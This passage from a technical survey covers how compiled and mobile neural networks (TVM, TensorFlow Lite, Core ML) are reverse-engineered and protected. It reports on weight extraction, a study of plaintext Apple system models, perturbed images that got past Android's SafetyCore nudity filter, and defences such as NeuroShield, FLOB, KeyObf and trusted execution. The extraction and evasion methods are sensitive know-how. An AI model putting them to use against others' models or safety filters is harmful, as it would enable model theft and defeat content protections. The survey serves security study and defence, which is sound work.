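TVM has two ways of choosing the scales. The global mode uses the same scale for different operators. If the weights, inputs and outputs all share one scale s, then M = s · s / s = s, and multiplying each integer by M gives the approximate weight, as NeuroDeX does. The KL divergence mode uses sample data to choose a scale for each operator. The same multiplication then gives weights that are wrong by an unknown factor, which differs from layer to layer.

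NeuroDeX estimates these factors by training. It runs the compiled program on images and records the outputs, then adjusts only the factors until the rebuilt network gives similar outputs. ResNet18 has about 11.7 million parameters but only about 20 layers with weights, so there are few factors to estimate. Li and colleagues used 5,000 images. Training the same architecture from random weights on those images produced a copy that matched at most 0.6% of the program's labels.

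They tested four networks in each mode:

| Mode | Lowest agreement on the top label | Lowest agreement within the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Global scale | 26.4% | 40.6% |
| KL divergence | 73.0% | 96.4% |

On average over the eight programs, the copy agreed with the program 72% of the time for the top label and 86% for the top five. These percentages don't measure how often either was right. With 1,000 possible labels, even 26.4% agreement is far above chance, but a copy that disagrees on more than a quarter of its labels is much worse than the near-perfect copies of unquantised programs.

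The global mode gave worse results even though its weights should be easier to restore. The low scores came from MnasNet and MobileNetv2, the two smallest networks. Li and colleagues suggest that a single global scale leaves these networks with several labels almost tied, so small differences between integer and ordinary arithmetic change the predicted label. The other mode may also have benefited from its training step, which fits the copy to the program's actual outputs.

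A quantised program contains the integers, multiplications and shifts it needs to run, so an analyst who only wanted an exact copy could keep them as they are. NeuroDeX instead converts the weights back to floating-point numbers, because the resulting model is easier to reuse, retrain and attack. Its 72% is therefore not a limit on what a quantised program reveals.

### AI agents in 2026

NeuroDeX gives its language model small tasks, usually one question about one function. By 2026, researchers were giving AI agents much larger reverse-engineering tasks on general software. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues found that agents often analysed machine instructions effectively without a decompiler. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a group of agents that repeatedly correct decompiled code until it compiles and runs again. Neither project tested compiled neural networks, but both skills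 would help with the functions that NeuroDeX left to a person.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), researchers gave AI agents what a decompiler tries to recover, the architecture and weights of a network. The network was a small one that plays the video game Breakout, and OpenAI's model Astra had written its weights directly, without training. The agents also received the game's rules and source code. They had to translate the network into ordinary Python code without running the network or simulating the game.

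Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 separately found that the network ignores the bricks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which couldn't write a strong Breakout network itself, produced a translation that matched the network in every game state. So with the architecture and weights, an agent could both copy the network and explain its strategy. This network was unusually easy to read because only 4% of its weights were set, with a typical size of 10. In a network that the researchers trained in the usual way, nearly all the weights were set, with a typical size of 0.08. The agents' success may not carry over to networks like that.

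## Core ML and TensorFlow Lite: model files inside phones and apps

Most networks on phones are easier to study than the compiled programs that DnD, BTD and NeuroDeX decompile. Developers usually ship them in a mobile format such as Google's TensorFlow Lite, Apple's Core ML or PyTorch's ExecuTorch. According to *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for AI on phones, these files hold the network's structure, operators and weights, the shapes of its inputs and outputs, and extras such as labels or a vocabulary. The code that does the arithmetic is in a separate runtime. In TVM's terms, the model file combines the graph JSON with the parameter blob, and the generic runtime replaces the operator library.

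### Inside a TensorFlow Lite file

A TensorFlow Lite file has the letters "TFL3" near its start, and a public schema from TensorFlow defines every field. For a small network with a 7×7 convolution, a ReLU and a 3×3 max pooling, the main contents would look like this invented summary:

```
tensors:
  0  image          [1, 224, 224, 3]   FLOAT32  buffer 0
  1  conv1/kernel   [64, 7, 7, 3]      FLOAT32  buffer 1
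  2  conv1/Relu     [1, 112, 112, 64]  FLOAT32  buffer 0
  3  pool1/MaxPool  [1, 56, 56, 64]    FLOAT32  buffer 0
operators:
  CONV_2D      inputs [0, 1]  outputs [2]
               padding SAME, stride 2x2, dilation 1x1,
               fused activation RELU
  MAX_POOL_2D  inputs [2]     outputs [3]
               padding SAME, stride 2x2, filter 3x3
buffers:
  0  empty
  1  37,632 bytes of weights
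```

The operators are listed in the order they run, and the tensor numbers show how they connect. For example, the pooling operator reads tensor 2, which the convolution writes. Tensors whose values exist only while the network runs point to buffer 0, which is always empty, so a tensor that points to any other buffer holds weights or other constants.

The file also has fields for settings that TVM's graph JSON leaves out, including stride, dilation, pooling window and padding. Padding has only two possible values: VALID, which adds no border, and SAME, which adds as much as the output size requires. For this convolution, SAME adds 2 rows above and 3 below. The usual PyTorch ResNet adds 3 rows on each side, which fits neither value, so a converter has to put a separate PAD operator before the convolution. An analyst can therefore tell the two designs apart from the model file, whereas with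 TVM the difference shows only in the machine code.

The schema requires weights for built-in operators to be stored row by row, so there is no blocked layout to undo. It allows a shuffled order for some 8-bit fully connected layers, but a field in the file indicates when it is used.

Quantised weights are easier to restore from a TensorFlow Lite file than from a compiled program. The file lists the scale and zero point of each quantised tensor, sometimes with a separate scale for every channel, so an analyst can convert the integers directly to approximate weights. With compiled programs, NeuroDeX sometimes had to estimate a factor for each layer because the compiler had merged the scales into a single multiplier.

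All this description takes up very little space. In one example from the guide to TensorFlow's Model Analyzer, a tool that prints a file's contents, everything except the constant data takes up 1,476 bytes of a 16,789,044-byte file. The printout also includes the names "flatten_input" and "dense_1". TVM usually replaces such names with p0 and p1, but TensorFlow Lite keeps a name for each tensor to help with debugging and with importing the model back into TensorFlow. Google's *Adding metadata to LiteRT models* explains that developers can add a description of the model and of its inputs and outputs, such as an RGB image or a bounding box.

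The format also changes slowly. New fields must go at the end of each table so that older files stay readable, whereas a Relax executable needs a matching runtime.

### How Core ML splits a model

Core ML has three file types:

- **.mlmodel** is a single file with the architecture, the weights and the metadata.
- **.mlpackage** is a folder that keeps the architecture separate from the weights. Apple's *Updating a Model File to a Model Package* lists this separation and editable metadata among its advantages.
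- **.mlmodelc** is the compiled bundle that an iPhone or Mac loads.

An app can include the compiled bundle or download it from Apple's servers after its first launch, and developers can encrypt it, according to *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026). When a developer called ssunbell compiled the language model OpenELM-270M, the bundle contained five files. The weights were in weight.bin, the only file in its folder. The metadata was in a JSON file, and two small binary files held other Core ML data.

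The fifth file, model.mil, describes the network as a program in Apple's Model Intermediate Language (MIL). A simplified, invented version for the small convolutional network might be:

```
main(image: fp16 [1, 3, 224, 224])
  w = const(fp16 [64, 3, 7, 7], file "weights/weight.bin", offset 64)
  c = conv(x=image, weight=w, strides=[2, 2], pad=[3, 3, 3, 3],
           dilations=[1, 1], groups=1)
  r = relu(x=c)
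  m = max_pool(x=r, kernel_sizes=[3, 3], strides=[2, 2],
               pad=[1, 1, 1, 1])
  return m
```

Core ML's model text is similar to the Relay text in TVM's archive for microcontrollers, but the device needs the Core ML text to run the network. The text gives each weight array's data type, shape and position in weight.bin, so an analyst can find all the numbers without guessing.

"Compiled" means something different in Core ML than in TVM. Agyemang and colleagues explain that Apple's software translates the MIL program on the device, either into calls to Apple's library for ordinary processors or into a program for the Neural Engine, Apple's accelerator. Older bundles describe the network in the Espresso format instead of MIL, and some bundles also contain data precompiled for particular devices.

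| Information | TVM's classic files | TensorFlow Lite | Core ML bundle with MIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology | graph JSON | operator list and tensor numbers | model.mil |
| Operator types | function names | operator codes | model.mil |
| Operator attributes | mostly in machine code | a field for each setting | arguments in model.mil |
| Operator code | operator library | generic runtime | Apple's system libraries |
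| Weights | parameter blob | buffers in the same file | weights/weight.bin |
| Names and notes | mostly lost | tensor names, optional metadata | metadata.json and build details |

### 1,137 artifacts from Apple's systems

Apple's operating systems contain hundreds of Core ML models for tasks such as filtering text messages, predicting battery charging and recognising the phrase that wakes Siri. Agyemang and colleagues collected them from six system images covering iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TVs, from an iPhone X, and from a virtual iPhone with Apple's usual restrictions removed. The collection contained 98 .mlmodel files, 909 compiled bundles and 130 loose data files.

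These 1,137 artifacts include duplicates, because the same model often appears on several systems. All 22 .mlmodel files from the iPad image are identical to the iPhone's. The collection also includes models that aren't neural networks, such as ensembles of decision trees.

The researchers wrote a program that examined each artifact without running it. It recorded the format version, the type of model, the weight files and any metadata about the model's origin:

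| Finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Artifacts examined | 1,137 |
| Artifacts with learned parameters in plaintext | 368 |
| Weight files found | 687 (762.62 MiB) |
| Weight files that passed as plain 32-bit numbers | 281 (369.61 MiB) |
| Artifacts that declare quantised storage | 262 |
| Artifacts with metadata about their origin | 463 |
| Artifacts with an internal Apple build token | 166 |

They found no encryption that their program could recognise in any of the artifacts. The weights come in four kinds of container, each a set of raw numbers with at most a small header or index.

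### What "plaintext" means in the study

An artifact counts as plaintext if someone can read its learned parameters without a key. For .mlmodel files, the program looked for fields that hold parameters. For compiled bundles, it sampled up to 64 KiB of each weight file and tried reading the sample as 32-bit numbers from several starting points. A weight file counted as plaintext if at least 95% of the values were finite and their standard deviation was below one million.

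This test should reject encrypted data. Encrypted bytes look random, and about 99.6% of random 32-bit patterns are finite numbers, so the first condition alone would not reject them. But random patterns also include values as large as 10³⁸, which push the standard deviation far above the limit.

A file can also pass if every sampled value is the same. This happened with 43 of the 281 files, which make up 192.47 of the reported 369.61 MiB, or more than half. A long run of identical numbers is a sign that the sampled part isn't encrypted, but it doesn't show that the file holds readable weights. Without these files, 238 files and 177.14 MiB remain.

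The test can also miss readable weights. Four 8-bit weights read together as one 32-bit number often produce an implausibly large value, so an ordinary quantised file can fail the test just as an encrypted one does. The scan couldn't identify the contents of 366 weight files, and Agyemang and colleagues read those with tools written for each format. They also note that plaintext could lie outside the sampled regions, and call 368 a lower bound. That is probably right for the number of readable artifacts, but the figure for volume may be too high.

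Running the models gives better evidence that their weights are readable. Of the 166 bundles with a MIL program, the researchers converted 155 into .mlpackage folders that Apple's standard desktop tools could load and use for predictions, which requires readable weights. They assumed, but didn't verify, that the converted models behave exactly as they do on a phone.

### Missing parts of a readable model

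The conversions and direct readings revealed details that Apple hadn't published. The Siri wake-word network, for example, has a five-layer encoder, 163 output classes and weights compressed to 8 bits. The recovered file also gives the exact layer arrangement and quantisation scheme.

The text-message filters differ between languages in both design and weights. The Indian-English and Brazilian-Portuguese versions take text as input and have nine layers. The US-English version has 21 layers, and its metadata shows that Apple converted it from PyTorch 2.1.2. A settings file beside it sets the threshold score for counting a message as promotional at 0.85.

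But the US-English network takes an array of 512 × 256 numbers, not text, and the researchers found no file with the tokenizer or embedding that turns a message into that array. They had to test the network with a made-up substitute, so their results for this network may not match what happens on a phone. All four kinds of information about the network were available, but the files weren't enough to reproduce the whole filter.

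### Build tokens and other metadata

All 166 MIL bundles contain a token from Apple's internal model database. They also contain the compiler and exporter versions and details of the training software, such as TensorFlow 2.11.0. One model's description includes the address of an internal storage location, but every public address the researchers tried returned an error.

Each build has its own token, which works like a serial number and reveals nothing about the network's structure or weights. Three of the Apple TV bundles differ from their counterparts on other systems only in the token; their weights are the same. Agyemang and colleagues argue that someone could use the tokens to connect releases and identify unannounced models. This could interest a competitor or a journalist, but it is much less serious than exposed weights.

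### Apple's response

Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports, about the build tokens, the internal storage address, and a crash that occurs when an app loads one of Apple's own hand-gesture models. They say Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports, replying that the crash affects only the app that causes it and "does not cross a security boundary". The researchers agree with this assessment.

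None of the reports was about the plaintext weights, so Apple's reply doesn't show whether the company considers them a problem. It may not, since many of the models do routine jobs and have little value to a competitor.

The researchers also chose not to report that nothing seemed to check the weights when a model loads. On the virtual iPhone, which they fully controlled, they changed four numbers in a model that decides how to present suggestions, and the model's answer changed for seven of eight test inputs. An ordinary iPhone keeps its system files on a sealed, read-only volume, which prevents this change even though the weights are readable.

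### SafetyCore on Android

In November 2024, Google introduced SafetyCore, an Android system service that detects sensitive images. Google Messages uses it to blur pictures that appear to contain nudity. Its neural network runs on the phone, so the pictures don't have to go to a server. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, found that the network was stored as an unencrypted TensorFlow Lite file and that all Android devices shared the same model.

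The weights were quantised, but the researchers converted them back to ordinary floating-point numbers and saw no significant difference between the copy and the original. They used the copy to make small changes to three harmless pictures, and Google Messages blurred all three. They say the same approach lets explicit pictures through, but they didn't illustrate this for ethical reasons. They conclude that anyone could bypass the filter completely for any picture. Their published examples cover only three images on one version of the service, which is too few to support that claim, though they do show a real weakness. Because every phone has the same network, an attacker needs to extract it only once. The existing altered pictures might not work against a new version of the model.

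An attempt to reconstruct training images from the network failed. Guyomard and colleagues think it failed because the images in each category were too varied and the categories overlapped. This was one attempt on one network, but it suggests that complete access to a model's weights doesn't always expose its training images.

### How many apps have exposed models

Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, which found that 41% of apps that used machine learning did not protect their models. Researchers could still extract the models from 66% of the apps that did, so an outsider could copy models from about 80% of the apps overall. The study is now five years old and counts apps, so its figures can't be compared directly with the 368 of 1,137 Apple artifacts.

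An extracted file isn't always usable, as Apple's US-English filter shows. Li and colleagues also describe DeMistify, a tool that extracts models from apps and reuses the app code that works with them. It ran 82.73% of the models, so for most apps the code that prepares the input was available along with the network.

### Files compiled for one accelerator

A file compiled for a particular accelerator can reveal much less. In *AccretionLink*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) ran EmbeddingGemma, a text network with about 300 million parameters, on the Tensor G5 chip in a Pixel 10 phone. The file was still in the TensorFlow Lite format, but its graph had only one operator, DISPATCH_OP, which takes 256 integers and returns 768 numbers.

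A TensorFlow Lite file can keep a network's layers, connections and settings out of its public part because the schema allows custom operators as well as built-in ones. A built-in operator has a fixed list of settings, such as the stride of a convolution. A custom operator can have a name and a block of data in any format its developer chooses, and that block can hold the network's structure. The weights still have to be on the phone, but their order and format depend on the chip.

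An analyst would have to decode the chip's own program, which took Bryngelson a great deal of work for Apple's Neural Engine. Making the accelerator appear to be missing, as NeuroScope does, probably wouldn't help, because the file has no ordinary operators for the main processor to run instead.

The protection may be weaker in practice. A file for the Tensor G5 doesn't work on other chips, so an app for many kinds of phone probably also needs a generic version of the network, and an attacker could open that one instead. Alpay and Alpay had such a version of EmbeddingGemma for ordinary processors. On the same test input, its output was almost identical to the G5 version's, with a cosine similarity of 0.9989.

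Apple is also moving towards more compilation for specific hardware. In June 2026 it presented Core AI, the successor to Core ML. Dr. Web's *Apple Core AI* (2026) reports that models come as .aimodel files, which developers can inspect in Xcode. InfoQ (2026) reports that Core AI automatically adapts a model to the device's hardware. This normally happens when the app first runs, so the shipped file has to describe the network in a general form, much as a Core ML bundle does. Developers can do this step in advance on their own computers, which may leave less of that general description on the phone.

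Apple also advertises a debugger that traces a tensor's values back to the developer's original Python code. If finished apps kept the information the debugger uses, they could reveal more about a network's development than Core ML's build tokens do. Agyemang and colleagues collected only models in Core ML formats, so their results don't show what an .aimodel file reveals.

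## NeuroShield and other protections: what each one hides

A developer who doesn't want to ship a readable network can disguise the machine code, encrypt the files, move the weights somewhere less obvious, or run the network in a part of the device that the owner can't inspect. NeuroShield (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is a modified version of TVM that disguises machine code to hide operator types and attributes from decompilers such as DnD and BTD.

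### Why ordinary obfuscation doesn't work

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same job but is harder to understand. General-purpose obfuscators, which work on any software, rely on four main techniques:

- **Opaque predicates** are added if-statements that always turn out the same way, with dummy code in the branch that never runs.
- **Control-flow flattening** cuts a function into pieces and puts them inside one large loop that chooses the next piece, so the original loops are no longer visible.
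- **Virtualisation** translates the program into instructions for an invented processor and ships an interpreter for them.
- **Mixed Boolean-arithmetic (MBA)** replaces a simple calculation with a complicated equivalent. For example, x + y becomes (x OR y) + (x AND y), where OR and AND work on the individual bits.

Zhong and colleagues name four properties of compiled networks that make these techniques ineffective.

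Each operator, or small fused group of operators, has its own function in the operator library. Obfuscators rewrite the inside of each function but leave the calls unchanged, so an analyst still knows where an operator begins and ends, and can get the addresses of its input, weights and output from the function's arguments.

Compiled networks also have almost no branches that depend on the input, so BTD's single run still covers all the real code and leaves out the dummy code behind an opaque predicate.

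Mixed Boolean-arithmetic (MBA) works only on integers, so it can't disguise a network's floating-point arithmetic. It can disguise how a compiled network calculates memory addresses, but the processor still has to use the true address, and a tool that records memory accesses will log it.

Finally, the loops are regular. One pass through the outer loop usually finishes one output number, and the others use the same formula with different addresses, so an analyst needs to work out the formula only once.

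To test this, the researchers extended BTD to record a function until it writes the first output number for the last time, and to interpret more kinds of instruction. They ran this version on six networks, each protected by four obfuscators. Three of the networks classify images (MNIST, ResNet and MobileNet). The paper groups the other three (FastText, the protein model ESM and ALBERT) as language models.

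| Obfuscator | Techniques | Functions recovered | Running time of the protected program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusor | opaque predicates | 546 of 546 | up to 13% longer |
| OLLVM | flattening, opaque predicates, MBA | 546 of 546 | 1.8 to 7.1 times as long |
| Tigress | virtualisation, opaque predicates | 522 of 546 | 194 to 633 times as long |
| Loki | virtualisation, MBA | 10 of 10 | more than 1,700 times as long |

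The attack recovered 1,624 of 1,648 functions, or 98.5%. The 24 failures were all in Tigress's versions of ESM and ALBERT, where the recordings exceeded a one-terabyte limit. Loki's total is small because only the two smallest networks still ran after Loki processed them.

Ordinary obfuscation did slow the attack. Tigress increased the time needed for the three image networks from 38 minutes to almost seven days. DnD, which never runs the program, recovered none of the 82 image-network functions after OLLVM, Tigress or Loki had changed their loops, though it recovered all of them after Fusor. So ordinary obfuscation can still help when an analyst has a copy of the firmware but no way to run it.

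### What NeuroShield changes

NeuroShield works inside the compiler, so it can change the network's graph before any machine code exists. It makes three changes.

**Flexible fusion** puts several major operators into one function. TVM normally fuses a convolution only with simple steps that follow it, such as a ReLU. NeuroShield can fuse a convolution, a ReLU and a second convolution. Suppose both convolutions have 3×3 kernels and 64 output channels, and the first takes a colour image. Each output number then depends on 576 intermediate values (3 × 3 × 64), and each of those is a sum of 27 products passed through a ReLU. BTD's rules are written for a single sum of products, not for 576 sums nested inside another sum.

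**Fake operators** give the program branches that depend on the input. Before compiling, NeuroShield runs the training data through the network and records the range of values that each operator's outputs take. In the paper's example, one number in a convolution's output always lies between 1.5 and 2.5. The compiled function checks this number before continuing:

| Value | What runs next |
|---|---|
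| below 1.5 | a fake addition |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | the real ReLU |
| above 2.5 | a fake convolution |

Ordinary inputs reach the ReLU, but random noise may not, in which case BTD analyses an operator that isn't part of the network. With two fake operators beside each of three real ones, a function has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible paths. The fake operators take their weights from random positions among the real ones, so they add almost nothing to the size of the weights.

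NeuroShield's branches are harder for an analysis tool to ignore than Fusor's. Fusor checks whether two floating-point numbers are exactly equal, which almost never happens, so a tool can recognise the pattern and skip the branch. NeuroShield's comparisons can be true or false. Given five days on each of four networks, the symbolic execution tool angr worked out the paths through 82 of 87 functions protected by Fusor, but only 1 of 34 protected by NeuroShield.

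**Reordered computation** swaps the loops so that the function works on all the output numbers together. In a convolution with a 5×5 kernel, a 28×28 input and a 24×24 output, the first output number is normally finished after 25 multiplications. If the function instead applies the first weight to all 576 outputs, then the second weight, and so on, the first output number is finished only after 13,825 of the 14,400 multiplications. BTD then has to record nearly the whole function to get one complete formula.

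### How well it works

The researchers tested the changes separately and together. "Vision" means the three image networks, and "language" means FastText, ESM and ALBERT.

| Protection | DnD, vision | BTD, vision | BTD, language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 of 82 | 82 of 82 | 464 of 464 |
| Reordering only | 65 of 82 | 82 of 82 | 464 of 464 |
| Fusion only | 4 of 33 | 4 of 33 | 265 of 426 |
| Fusion and fake operators | 0 of 33 | 1 of 33 | 201 of 426 |
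| All three | 0 of 33 | 1 of 33 | 201 of 426 |

With all protections enabled, BTD's recovery rate falls to 3.03% for vision networks and 47.18% for language networks. The vision figure represents a single recovered function, so a slightly different set of networks could easily have given 0% or 6%. Most of the protection comes from fusion. Reordering alone doesn't stop BTD, but it makes BTD take about three times as long on vision networks and four times as long on language networks.

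The language networks do worse because NeuroShield can't fuse much of them. It never fuses an operator into the next one if several later operators use its output. This is very common in transformers such as ALBERT, where the input to each attention block feeds three separate matrix multiplications. Fusion reduced the vision networks from 82 functions to 33, but the language networks only from 464 to 426. The functions that BTD could still recover mostly combine the results of several operators or are simple steps on a shortcut path. The researchers also limited fusion to two major operators in the transformers, compared with three in the other networks, because fusing more would have slowed them down too much.

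A recovery rate of 47% may overstate what an attacker gains, because an element-wise addition reveals much less than a large matrix multiplication. The published results don't show how many of the 201 recovered functions were of each operator type.

The fake operators raise a more serious doubt. They mislead BTD because it uses random inputs. Zhong and colleagues argue that attackers rarely have valid inputs, since they don't know how the application scales its images or splits its text into tokens. This is reasonable if the attacker has only the compiled network. But someone with the whole app can let it prepare the input and record the network while it processes an ordinary photograph. The real path would then run every time, and the recovery rate would probably return to about the level of fusion alone, 12% for vision and 62% for language. The researchers didn't test this.

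### What it costs and what it leaves visible

NeuroShield makes the six networks 7.8% to 36.1% slower. ALBERT's figure excludes reordering, which would have more than doubled its running time. The machine code grows by 9% to 202%. This matters little for large networks such as ESM, whose code triples from about 239 to 722 kilobytes but whose weights take up 30 megabytes. The working memory grows by 3% to 42%, which could be a problem on a microcontroller.

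The protection also reduces accuracy slightly, because an unusual but genuine input can fall outside the recorded range and set off a fake operator. ESM's test accuracy fell from 89.31% to 85.96%, probably because its ranges came from only 4,674 training examples. The other networks lost at most 0.46 percentage points. The researchers recommend widening each range by about 50%, which would have covered every test input. But a wider range also makes random noise more likely to reach the real operator, so developers have to trade accuracy against protection.

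NeuroShield protects only operator types and attributes. Zhong and colleagues leave topology out of their tests because an analyst can read the connections from the function that calls the operators. Fusion hides the connections inside each fused function, but those between functions remain visible.

The weights stay in memory as ordinary numbers, though they are harder to use without the operators. A developer would also have to remove TVM's function names, which identify the operators. NeuroShield modifies Relay, which TVM dropped in version 0.20, so NeuroShield would have to be rewritten to work with a current release.

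### Disguising the arithmetic

FLOB, which Hu and colleagues released in July 2026, instead makes MBA work on floating-point numbers. The bits of a floating-point number include a separate exponent, so bit operations on them give meaningless results. FLOB therefore first converts each number to a very long integer. To add 3.75 and 1.5, for example, it could multiply both by 4 to get 15 and 6, calculate (15 OR 6) + (15 AND 6) = 15 + 6 = 21, and divide by 4 to get 5.25. The real expressions are much longer and include random extra variables that cancel out.

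FLOB uses 2,240 bits for each number, enough to represent every double-precision value without rounding. It turns multiplications into series of shifts and additions. The outputs were identical to the originals in all the tests, which covered seven networks and 125 settings.

BTD recovered 4.51% of the functions in the NeuroShield networks after FLOB had processed them. Hu and colleagues report that this is 32.82 percentage points lower than with NeuroShield, which implies a NeuroShield average of about 37%. NeuroShield's own results don't match that figure. They average 25% if the vision and language rates are weighted equally, or 44% if every function is. FLOB is clearly stronger on language networks, but NeuroShield's 3.03% on vision is lower than FLOB's average.

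FLOB's main problem is speed. Protecting all the floating-point operations made the networks 10 to 133 times slower, with an average of 62. ResNet18, which normally takes about 16 milliseconds per image on the test machine, would take at least 1.5 seconds. Even protecting only 10% of the operations made the networks about 40 times slower on average. This might be acceptable for a network that runs once a day, but not for one that processes video.

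FLOB may also be vulnerable to tools like NeuroScope, which examine an operator's data rather than its code, because the input and output tensors are still ordinary floating-point numbers in memory. Hu and colleagues argue that FLOB's extra memory traffic would confuse NeuroScope, but they didn't test this. Simplification tools could also reverse some of the obfuscation. At FLOB's mildest setting, the best of three such tools correctly simplified 64.7% of a sample of individual expressions.

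### Encrypting the files

Encryption at rest means storing a file so that nobody can read it without a key. It can cover any of the files, including the graph JSON, the parameter blob and a Core ML bundle. It protects them from someone who unpacks an app, finds a firmware image online or copies the storage of a device that is switched off.

Encrypting the parameter file protects the weights only until the network runs, because the runtime needs them as ordinary arrays in memory. An analyst who controls the device can wait until the app has decrypted the file and then copy the weights from memory.

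*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of the mobile apps that protect their models are vulnerable to this kind of memory dump. Zhong and colleagues make the same objection to packing, which compresses or encrypts a whole program and unpacks it at launch. Keeping the key in secure hardware doesn't prevent a dump if the decrypted model still ends up in ordinary memory.

Homomorphic encryption hides the weights by doing the arithmetic on encrypted numbers, without decrypting them. According to *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the method is several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference and still exposes the computation graph.

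### Renaming operators and moving the weights

A different way to protect a TensorFlow Lite file is to remove the parts that make it readable. Song and colleagues do this in KeyObf, which builds on two earlier tools, ModelObfuscator and DynaMO.

KeyObf gives every operator a random name, so one convolution might become "wripyx" and the next something else. The standard runtime doesn't recognise these names, so the developer compiles a custom version that does. KeyObf moves the weights from the model file into this runtime as constants. It also replaces the tensor shapes in the file with false ones and adds connections and layers that don't affect the result.

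Three programs that convert TensorFlow Lite files to other formats failed on the protected files because they couldn't recognise the operators. But the runtime still has to match each random name to the right function and find the right weights, so all the information is still on the device. To recover it, an analyst has to study machine code instead of opening a documented file, much as with a compiled TVM network. BTD and NeuroDeX already copy weights out of compiled programs.

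Song and colleagues measured how many weights an analyst could extract by monitoring the running program with a tool called DLModelExplorer:

| Protection | Weights extracted | Average inference time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 208.65 ms |
| ModelObfuscator | 97.76% | 335.00 ms |
| DynaMO | 51.60% | 388.00 ms |
| KeyObf | 48.90% | 391.31 ms |

ModelObfuscator, which renames operators and moves weights, hardly helped once the program was running. The other two did better because they change the weights themselves. They multiply one layer's weights by a factor α, then multiply by 1/α later in the network to cancel it. With α = 0.25, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.2, and a later layer multiplies the result by 4. An analyst who copies the weights from the scaled layer gets the wrong values, but the network's output doesn't change.

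KeyObf splits the correction into two factors. If the correction is 4, the file might hold 0.2 and the user's licence might hold 20 in encrypted form. Someone without the licence gets wrong outputs, even after bypassing the licence check. In tests on ResNet56, an attacker with 100 labelled images and 2,000 attempts always succeeded when 10 factors were missing and always failed when 88 or more were missing.

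The split protects against people who copy the model without paying, but much less against paying customers, because the runtime has to decrypt the factors before using them. KeyObf's threat model assumes that customers follow the rules and only inspect the files. A customer who watched the program's memory could probably read the factors, and the researchers list protecting the factors on the device as future work.

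KeyObf left accuracy almost unchanged, but inference took 88% longer on average, ranging from 21% longer for MobileNetV2 to 125% for ResNet44. These times come from a workstation, so the slowdown on a phone could be different.

### Giving each device a different copy

An attacker who extracts one copy of a network can use it to fool every other device with the same network, as the SafetyCore study showed. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a third of the attack papers they reviewed dealt with adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers did. Half of the defences focused on model theft.

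*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents VeilNN, which gives each user a slightly different network so that an adversarial example made for one copy is less likely to work on another. VeilNN adds groups of artificial neurons whose effects cancel out, makes small random changes to the weights, and splits, merges or inserts layers. The copies do the same job with similar accuracy. Attacks transferred from one device to another succeeded 49.19% less often on average, and up to 81.19% less often.

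VeilNN doesn't stop the owner of a device from reading the copy on it, and that copy is still a working network. VeilNN also requires the developer to produce and distribute a separate model for each user, which is harder than putting one file in an app store.

Watermarking leaves all four kinds of information readable, though it may help in a legal dispute. *THEMIS*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, inserts a hidden mark into finished models so that an owner can later show that a copy is theirs. The method worked on 81.14% of 403 apps from Google Play.

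### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a device whose memory the ordinary operating system can't read. If the decrypted network stays inside it, even someone with full control of Android can't copy the weights by the usual method of reading them from memory. Encryption at rest doesn't prevent that kind of copying, because it protects only the stored file.

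Most phones with Arm processors have a TEE called TrustZone, but it suits neural networks poorly. Moon and colleagues report that it typically has only 10 to 32 megabytes of memory and no access to the phone's accelerators. The ResNet in the NeuroShield tests has almost 45 megabytes of weights, so it wouldn't fit.

Researchers have therefore tried splitting networks between the TEE and unprotected hardware. DarkneTZ puts the last few layers in the TEE and leaves the rest unprotected. ShadowNet disguises the weights of the convolutions and other linear layers, runs these layers on the ordinary accelerator, and keeps the remaining steps in the TEE. The program then has to switch between the two after almost every layer, disguising and restoring the data each time. *TensorShield* (2025) protects only the most important tensors. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers large models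 that a developer has adapted using private data. It protects only some of the adapted parts, because putting all of them in the TEE causes long communication delays.

Song and colleagues cite a 2024 study that broke several of these split designs using public pretrained models, which many private networks start from. *Game of Arrows* (2025) found a common weakness in the quick disguises that developers apply to a language model's weights before sending them to an untrusted graphics processor. These disguises change the weights' size but not their direction. For example, the weights (2, 1) and (6, 3), treated as coordinates, have different sizes but point the same way, so an attacker with a similar public model may be able to match them. KeyObf's α also changes only the size of a layer's weights, so the same approach might work against it when the network comes from a public model.

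### ASGARD: putting the whole network inside

ASGARD runs the whole network in a protected virtual machine, a separate small computer simulated in software, and gives that machine direct control of the accelerator. A small trusted program called a hypervisor stops Android from reading the virtual machine's memory or reaching it through other hardware. Android passes in the input and gets back the output. When the network releases the accelerator, the hypervisor resets it so that no weights remain in its registers.

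Moon and colleagues built ASGARD on a Rockchip processor with an NPU, without changing the chipmaker's software. The complete virtual machine image, including the drivers but not the network, is 17.4 megabytes. MobileNetV1 ran 2.01% slower from start to finish than without protection, and 4.3 times as fast as in a simulated version of ShadowNet.

Most of the remaining slowdown comes from interrupts. When the NPU reaches an operator it can't run, it signals the main processor, and Android must handle the signal before the virtual machine can continue. ASGARD reduces these interrupts by reordering the network so that unsupported operators run together. For the decoder of a small transformer, this cut the number of exits from the virtual machine from 38 to 20 and the slowdown from 33.88% to 3.26%. Across six networks, the final version ran between 1.36% faster and 6.07% slower, while NeuroShield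 adds more running time and protects less.

ASGARD hides the weights better than the architecture. Android can't read the weights, but it can observe the interrupts. Each interrupt shows that the network has reached an operator the NPU doesn't support, and the time between two interrupts hints at which operators ran. Moon and colleagues think Android might also send false interrupts, so that the network continues before the NPU has finished. This could in principle expose some weights, but they consider full extraction difficult.

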